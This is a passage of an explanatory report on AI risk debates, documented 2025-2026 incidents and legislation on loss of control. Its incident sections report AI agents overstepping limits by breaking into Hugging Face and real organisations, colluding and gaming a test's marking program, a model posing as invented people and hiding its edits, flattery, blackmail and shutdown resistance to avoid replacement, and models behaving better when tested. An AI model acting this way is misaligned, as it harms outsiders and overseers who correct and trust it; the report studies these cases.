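| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
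| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field finds two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that warnings are overstated and that people can always turn a bad system off. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to have a drive to preserve themselves and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

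The clusters are looser than their names suggest. They are patterns of correlation between answers, and Field counts correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many people must have mixed views, since at least 20 per cent agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent agreed) and that such risks are overstated (43 per cent).

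As in the 2019 debate, safety researchers and academics disagreed more about control than about machines' drives. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to expect drives for self-preservation, with an average of 3.71 compared with 3.35 for academics. The gap was much larger on whether people can always turn AI off, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

These figures come from a small sample that may not be representative. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10 per cent responded. Experts who already cared about safety may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate the 77 per cent figure. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

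Field writes in the summary that only 21 per cent of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but elsewhere reports that 63 per cent were unfamiliar with it, which leaves 37 per cent who were familiar. The figures seem to conflict because of how the answers were grouped. The 21 per cent are those who said that they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. The 63 per cent combines those who had never heard of it with those who had *only* heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent presumably knew a little. So more than 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, though neither figure shows how many more.

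Experts who knew the idea well were less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals (29 per cent, against 41 per cent of the others). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having encountered the arguments. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers would be both worried and well read anyway. In a small experiment that could have helped settle this, each survey participant read one of four passages, one of them by Russell, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

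### Controllable agents and uncontrolled tools

The names of Field's clusters combine the question of whether a machine has its own goals with the separate question of whether people can control it.

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Has goals of its own** | A guide dog that would rather chase squirrels but stops when told | A machine that rebels and that nobody can stop |
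| **Has only the task it was given** | A calculator | A trading program that loses a fortune before anyone finds the off switch |

Controllable agents matter because they are roughly what LeCun hopes to build. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist in charge, and says "We will still be their boss". He also compares the relationship to the one between a doctoral student and a supervisor, except that a student is supposed to become independent. These assistants might have hardwired drives such as empathy and curiosity, which would make them more than tools, but people would still direct them.

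Neither argument for dismissing AI risk covers uncontrolled tools. Showing that a machine has no goals of its own rules out only the top row of the table, though it may feel like ruling out the danger. Russell's coffee agent would still be in the bottom right-hand cell. It would also be hard to place in Field's survey, since it avoids being switched off but has no "drive" to survive.

Some of Field's respondents noticed that the choice was too narrow and described harms that don't require a disobedient machine. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people think it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society, such as fake news or growing inequality. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" using AI unethically than about evil AI.

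### Where disputes about extinction begin

Work by Koçak and colleagues suggests that disagreements about AI risk mostly don't come from differing definitions of AGI. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI's dangers on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises and sorted these into types, such as causes, forecasts and definitions.

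They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about human extinction. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and looked for disagreements. They called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on another. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed on seven points, but only three were roots: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is relevant when a single failure could be final.

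Across all the pairs, 40 per cent of the roots concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts, 11 per cent values and only 4 per cent definitions. Definitions made up 10 per cent in the podcast's smaller debate about AI companions, where people argued over what counts as a real relationship, so the method can detect disputes over meaning when speakers have them.

In the same analysis, five guests argued that AI is no threat because it lacks evolved drives, and eight argued that AI systems are tools without independent will, so the danger comes from people who misuse them. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. On the pessimistic side, twelve guests described a system whose goals are incompatible with human survival, often with self-preservation as a means to those goals, and only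 four described a hostile uprising. Arguing that machines have no urge to rebel therefore responds to a scenario that few of the pessimists described.

Some well-known optimists don't rely on the argument that AI lacks drives. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of extinction are unfalsifiable, and that they are contradictory because they require machines to be clever enough to destroy the world yet dumb enough to follow rules blindly. Neither objection depends on what AGI means, though the second resembles Müller and Cannon's complaint about machines that can think of everything except changing their goals.

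Definitions may still matter more than the 4 per cent figure indicates. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. If a guest pictures AGI as a being with a will and says that AI can't be dangerous because it has no drives, the analysis may record this as a disagreement about causes rather than definitions. Two guests who mean different things by "AGI" may also not contradict each other on any premise the models could identify. The guests on one podcast, many of them scientists and technology executives, may also argue differently from the public.

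No published study appears to have tested directly whether a person's definition of AGI changes how much risk they see. Koçak and colleagues describe the arguments people gave but don't claim to know why they gave them. Field gave every participant the same definition of AGI, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so the survey can't be used to compare definitions. The experiments with Corion changed what people believed about a machine but didn't vary the definition of AGI. A direct test would give some experts Deutsch's definition and others one based on a test of abilities, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, then ask everyone how dangerous the same current systems are. If definitions cause people to dismiss the risk, the experts given Deutsch's definition should rate the systems as less dangerous.

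## Harm from AI systems that were carrying out their tasks

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, AI systems caused or nearly caused harm while working on tasks people had given them. This counts against the assumption that a machine must rebel to be dangerous. Some of the systems broke no rule, and others overstepped a limit to complete the task. In a few laboratory tests, models came closer to rebellion by acting to avoid being shut down or replaced, but researchers disagree about why they did so.

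### Harm without a broken rule

The flattery by ChatGPT that Mirsky discusses came from an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The model was giving people the kind of answer they tended to reward. A chatbot like this could comply with every request and still encourage someone to stop taking their medication.

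Other systems serve users badly by getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A program told to make some software pass its tests, for example, might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the software. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, catalogued cases from its own evaluations and concluded that the models were aware that the cheating was "not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway. Reward hacking is misalignment by any ordinary definition, but it doesn't always break a stated rule, and the goal is still the one the model was given.

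An AI agent can also cause harm by doing what its user asks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly bought access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. An agent that follows a criminal's instructions may be ignoring its developer's wishes, but it isn't pursuing goals of its own, and making it more obedient to its user would not help the victims.

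### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which many headlines blamed on a "rogue" agent, resulted from reward hacking. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the hacking test ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes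 the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Early reports, including one in The Decoder, said the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive. They had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason it found, so an agent could have several.

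| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that marked the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
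| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was marked, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work, in both cases to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check carefully how these motives were labelled, and they note that the two were often hard to tell apart.

The agents didn't need to break into Hugging Face to get the score they wanted. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out the answers the test expected. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the marking program would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

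The agents' reasoning contradicts LeCun's claim that they did exactly as they were asked, and shows that they broke rules mainly to complete the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test.

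A few agents held back. One identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it complied. In refusing, these agents disobeyed only other agents and kept to the limits OpenAI had intended. More such refusals would have made the incident smaller. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

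The 1,200 agents were at most about 6 per cent of those that OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Many of the rest had solvable tasks or never came across the messages, so their staying out doesn't show that they behaved well on principle. Among 533 agents that had been on the main message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Most of those agents had already been looking for ways to cheat, so they don't represent the whole group either.

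### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against people outside the test. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

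In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

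AISI writes that the agent did all this "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A mistake in some of the prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, which might have pushed the model towards more extreme methods. But AISI reports similar behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

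The model broke a standing rule set by its developer, Anthropic, without disobeying any instruction from the people running the test. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and had not told it to leave outsiders alone. Semafor commented that the agents "were doing what was asked of them", since the test was about attacking computer systems. But it also pointed out that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". By contrast, a chatbot that refuses a user's request because of its training disobeys the user while following its developer's rules.

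In August, AISI could not rule out that the model thought the maintainer was fictional, so its researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problem most pronounced in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies.

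One weakness of these replays is that the people in them were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. That suspicion could explain why the model attacked despite being told the people were real, but not why it said, when asked, that real people would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

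Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models could behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

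Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a fully simulated version of this kind of challenge, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

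OpenAI then cancelled the October release of that model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI considered the shortfall serious enough to stop the release, although neither fault is a rebellion.

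### What Anthropic found in four other incidents

Claude models had also broken into real organisations during tests that Anthropic ran itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four such incidents. In each, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. That it stopped may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the re-runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying to abandon the task and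 finding no way to do so. It might have done no harm if it had had a way to refuse.

Mythos 5 again worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

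Anthropic attributes the incidents to "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when that could lead to harm, and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". In a recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

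A company has an obvious interest in reporting that its models have no hidden aims, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. But in its report, Anthropic also admits a mistake. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said. For instance, Mythos 5 was more likely to say that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

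This correction affects nearly all the evidence about motives, including the reasons that Wijk and colleagues counted. Written reasoning is the best record of why an agent did something, but it can be incomplete or a rationalisation. The agent's actions are firmer evidence. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models kept working on the exercise or tried to stop it. A model with a hidden goal would presumably have used its access for something else at some point.

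### Models that acted to avoid being replaced

The evidence closest to rebellion comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke it. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) later tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

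Blackmailing somebody to stay in service looks like the act of a machine that wants to survive. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **A drive.** The model values its own continuation.
- **A means to a task.** The model has work to do and can't finish it after being replaced, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence.
- **Role-play.** The model has learned from countless stories what a threatened AI does next, and continues the story.

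One result in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, suggests a drive for self-preservation. The model still resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when the emails said that its replacement would be more capable and share its values. A model that cared only about its work should have welcomed a better successor. However, Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and the system card says the model preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available.

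In a different experiment, models appear to have resisted shutdown as a means of finishing their task. For *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to completing the problems it had been told to solve. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they report that the resistance disappeared when they instructed the model that shutting down took priority over finishing.

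If a model resisted shutdown because it strongly wanted to survive, clearer instructions should not stop it from resisting. But Palisade later found that some other models, including Grok 4, still sometimes resisted under more explicit instructions. The explanation that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task therefore fits o3 well but fits these other models less well.

Role-play is the hardest explanation to test. Language models are trained to continue texts plausibly, and discovering an affair in an inbox hours before a shutdown resembles a thriller plot, so the model may have been continuing the story. If it were only playing a part, it should have blackmailed most often when it thought the situation was invented. Anthropic found the opposite. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in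 which it said it was being tested. This is evidence against the role-play explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model that recognises a test may behave well to pass, and what models say they believe is unreliable.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes more realistic tests, which vary whether the model faces replacement and how much autonomy it has. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish records of these tests from records of real use. If a model resisted replacement in such a test, it would be much harder to argue that it was only playing a character in a story.

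The Hugging Face incident provides evidence from a less artificial setting, and most of it counts against a strong survival drive. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others cheat. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it went ahead. Another had plenty of its budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This reasoning fits an agent that valued continuing to run mainly as a way to pass the test. A third hesitated to give up its remaining time, so the agents weren't indifferent to ending, but they could be persuaded to accept it.

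The same behaviour is evidence against the view that the agents served only their assigned tasks. OpenAI had not asked them to help each other. Many shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some described this in their reasoning as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". Someone could call this a goal of the system's own, since no person assigned it. It might instead be a side effect of training models to be helpful, with the agents extending that helpfulness to one another. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't show which interpretation is right.

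Helping peers fell far short of a revolt, since the agents were helping each other pass the same test and seldom reasoned about deceiving people, though many worked on deceiving the marking program. But the case shows that "only the task it was given" is an idealisation, because real systems can acquire habits that nobody chose. A habit of cooperating with other agents could matter a great deal if those agents had a worse aim than cheating on a test.

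The table sorts the main cases by the kind of disobedience involved.

| Case | Kind of disobedience | What people asked for | What limit the system crossed | Whose goal it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | None | Helpful answers | No stated limit | Users' wish for approval |
| Reward hacking in METR's tests, 2025 | None, or rule-breaking if a rule forbade it | Success at a measured task | The user's intention | The assigned score |
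| Attacks with AI agents, autumn 2026 | None towards the user | Help with break-ins | The victims' security | The attackers' |
| Agent that stayed out of the Hugging Face attack | Refusal, towards other agents | A solution to a security task | None | OpenAI's |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Rule-breaking for the task | A solution to a security task | The authorised target | The assigned score, and sometimes other agents' |
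| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Rule-breaking for the task | Data from a simulated network | Anthropic's rule against deception, and the intended scope of the test | The assigned challenge |
| Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents | Rule-breaking for the task | Data from a fictional target | The security of real organisations | The assigned challenge |
| o3 in Palisade's shutdown test | Rule-breaking when told to allow the shutdown | Answers to maths problems | The shutdown | Probably the assigned task |
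| Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail test | Possibly rebellion | Work at a fictional company | The engineer's decision to replace it | Disputed: its own, its task's or a story's |

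## How laws and policy debates treat autonomy and loss of control

A law that applied only to machines with wills of their own would have missed most of these incidents, because the agents were working on tasks that people had set. The main American and European texts on advanced AI don't have that limit, and mostly apply to systems above a certain level of computing power or ability. They treat loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, as one danger among several. Politicians who want such rules often describe the danger as something closer to a revolt by machines.

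### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

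1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and that pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

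A hypothetical, far more capable version of the hospital system that was told to shorten a waiting list can do nearly any mental work a person can, runs for months without supervision, and pursues only what the hospital asks for. It has the first characteristic, operational autonomy, because the bill doesn't specify who must choose the broad objectives. It has the second by assumption.

The third characteristic depends on what the system could do, regardless of its goals. If it can rewrite its own software to work faster, and a rewrite could remove the logs that staff use to check on it, it has the characteristic even if it never removes them. If it has no access to its own code, it lacks the characteristic for now, but it might still qualify if an engineer could grant that access in an afternoon.

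The word "independently" could mean "without human help" or "on its own initiative". The second reading would exclude a system that rewrote itself only when told to, so a developer's lawyer could argue for it, but the first seems more natural in a clause about capacity. On the first reading, the definition can cover obedient systems but excludes any that can't modify themselves. A brilliant machine that would design a deadly virus for anyone who asked would therefore not be a superintelligence under the bill if nobody could easily adapt it to change its own workings.

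This gap matters less because the developers' duties don't depend on the definition. They apply to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer that ignored them would pay at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence mainly affects what the department must study and report to Congress, including options such as nationalisation.

The bill's definition of "artificial intelligence" covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this might exclude Deutsch's disobedient AGI, which would choose its own objectives. A court would probably avoid that reading, since the bill also lists the pursuit of unintended goals as a danger. But the wording suggests that the drafters had ordinary, task-driven systems in mind.

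The bill is much broader on loss of control, where any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a system:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters its rules or safety constraints without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend
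- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face would qualify on several grounds, without any finding about their motives. The hospital system that removed patients from the list would probably qualify too, because it went beyond what the hospital intended.

A chatbot that answered in French after a user had told it to use English would also cause a loss-of-control scenario, at least if the user counts as an operator. A system that declined a manager's order to delete patient records would be behaving contrary to its instructions too, even if its designers had trained it to decline. Mirsky's guide robot could cause a loss-of-control scenario every time it disobeyed its handler to keep them out of traffic. Exempting refusals that the designers intended would fix this.

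Loss of control is one kind of "adverse AI incident" in the bill. Others include the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. An obedient system could contribute to all of these. The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), gives national security, civil liberties and labour protections as the reasons for the programme.

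Supporters put more weight on catastrophe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks", though it finds a handful of small issues in it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

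### The Sanders-Casar ban

A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats the Hawley-Blumenthal condition about human-level performance almost word for word, including the extension to systems that somebody could "easily" modify. But it drops the conditions about long autonomous operation and self-modification, and replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range". A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it matches people at nothing else.

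Obedience therefore does not exempt a system from the ban. The improved hospital system would be illegal because of its ability alone. Most of what researchers call AGI would also be illegal, since the summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Two news reports missed that the ban includes systems that only match humans. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognition", and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also writes of a system that "exceeds" human ability. Roll Call also explains that superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI.

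The ban could apply to products that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra would arguably have met the definition. Individuals who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

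Sanders describes the bill's target differently than the bill's summary does. According to Axios, he called superintelligence a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". He asked Cappelletti whether people wanted something that "could act independently of human control". His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. A voter who heard only these remarks would think the bill was about machines that escape human control, but it would also ban a superintelligence that never tried to escape.

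The bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these are systems that can help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. A system that helps someone design a weapon is obeying that person, and one that deceives people could also be obeying a user, such as a fraudster.

Besides the ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he favoured "a more measured approach".

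Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the "Stop Rogue AI Act" on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill has a more frightening title but would require much less. It would direct a federal standards body to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely.

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". Its preamble describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention, which is operational autonomy. Because the level can vary, the phrase excludes very little. A program that drafts letters on request and an agent that runs for a week can both meet it.

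The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Russell's coffee-fetching agent could cause loss of control by resisting shutdown, while the other three risks could come from an obedient model.

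California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more exact about which harms count. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

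- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The virus-designing machine that fell outside the Hawley-Blumenthal definition meets the first condition by following instructions. An agent that a criminal sends to attack a bank can meet the second without any goal of its own. Only the third condition requires the system to escape someone's control. Oddly, an agent that carried out the same cyberattack while the criminal watched every step might meet none of them, because a human was overseeing it. The legislature may have thought that ordinary criminal law could deal with that criminal.

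The comparison with human crimes could reintroduce the question of will, because murder normally requires a state of mind as well as a death, and theft requires an intention to take someone else's property. If a court required proof of this mental element, it would have to decide whether a model can intend anything. The law refers to "conduct" that would be a crime if a human had committed it, which suggests that a court should imagine a person doing what the model did. That reading avoids the question of whether a model can have intentions, but no court is known to have tested it.

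SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include harm from such a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't define "loss of control". Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, which presumably exempts experiments like Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

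Based on the public facts, the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't obviously qualify as a critical safety incident under California law. It injured nobody, there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage, and the agents mostly deceived the program that marked the test. California may therefore not require a report even when agents seriously overstep their limits. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would count a chatbot slipping into French as loss of control.

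New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes how the original act listed "autonomous behavior" as a cause of safety incidents, alongside stolen models, failed safeguards and improper use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, replaces that list with California's definitions almost verbatim but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

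Both states define an AI model as one that pursues "explicit or implicit objectives", without requiring that humans set those objectives. The definitions would therefore cover self-governing machines as well as obedient ones.

| Text | What brings a system under it | Does it cover a capable, obedient system? | Role of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes, but it counts as superintelligence only if it could also modify itself | One kind of adverse incident |
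| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | For the ban, human-level ability or the ability to disempower humanity | Yes, and bans it | The sponsors' main argument, but not a condition of the ban |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | For the strictest rules, high-impact capabilities | Yes | One of four named systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes | One of three routes to catastrophe, and a ground for reporting |
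| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes | The same as in California |

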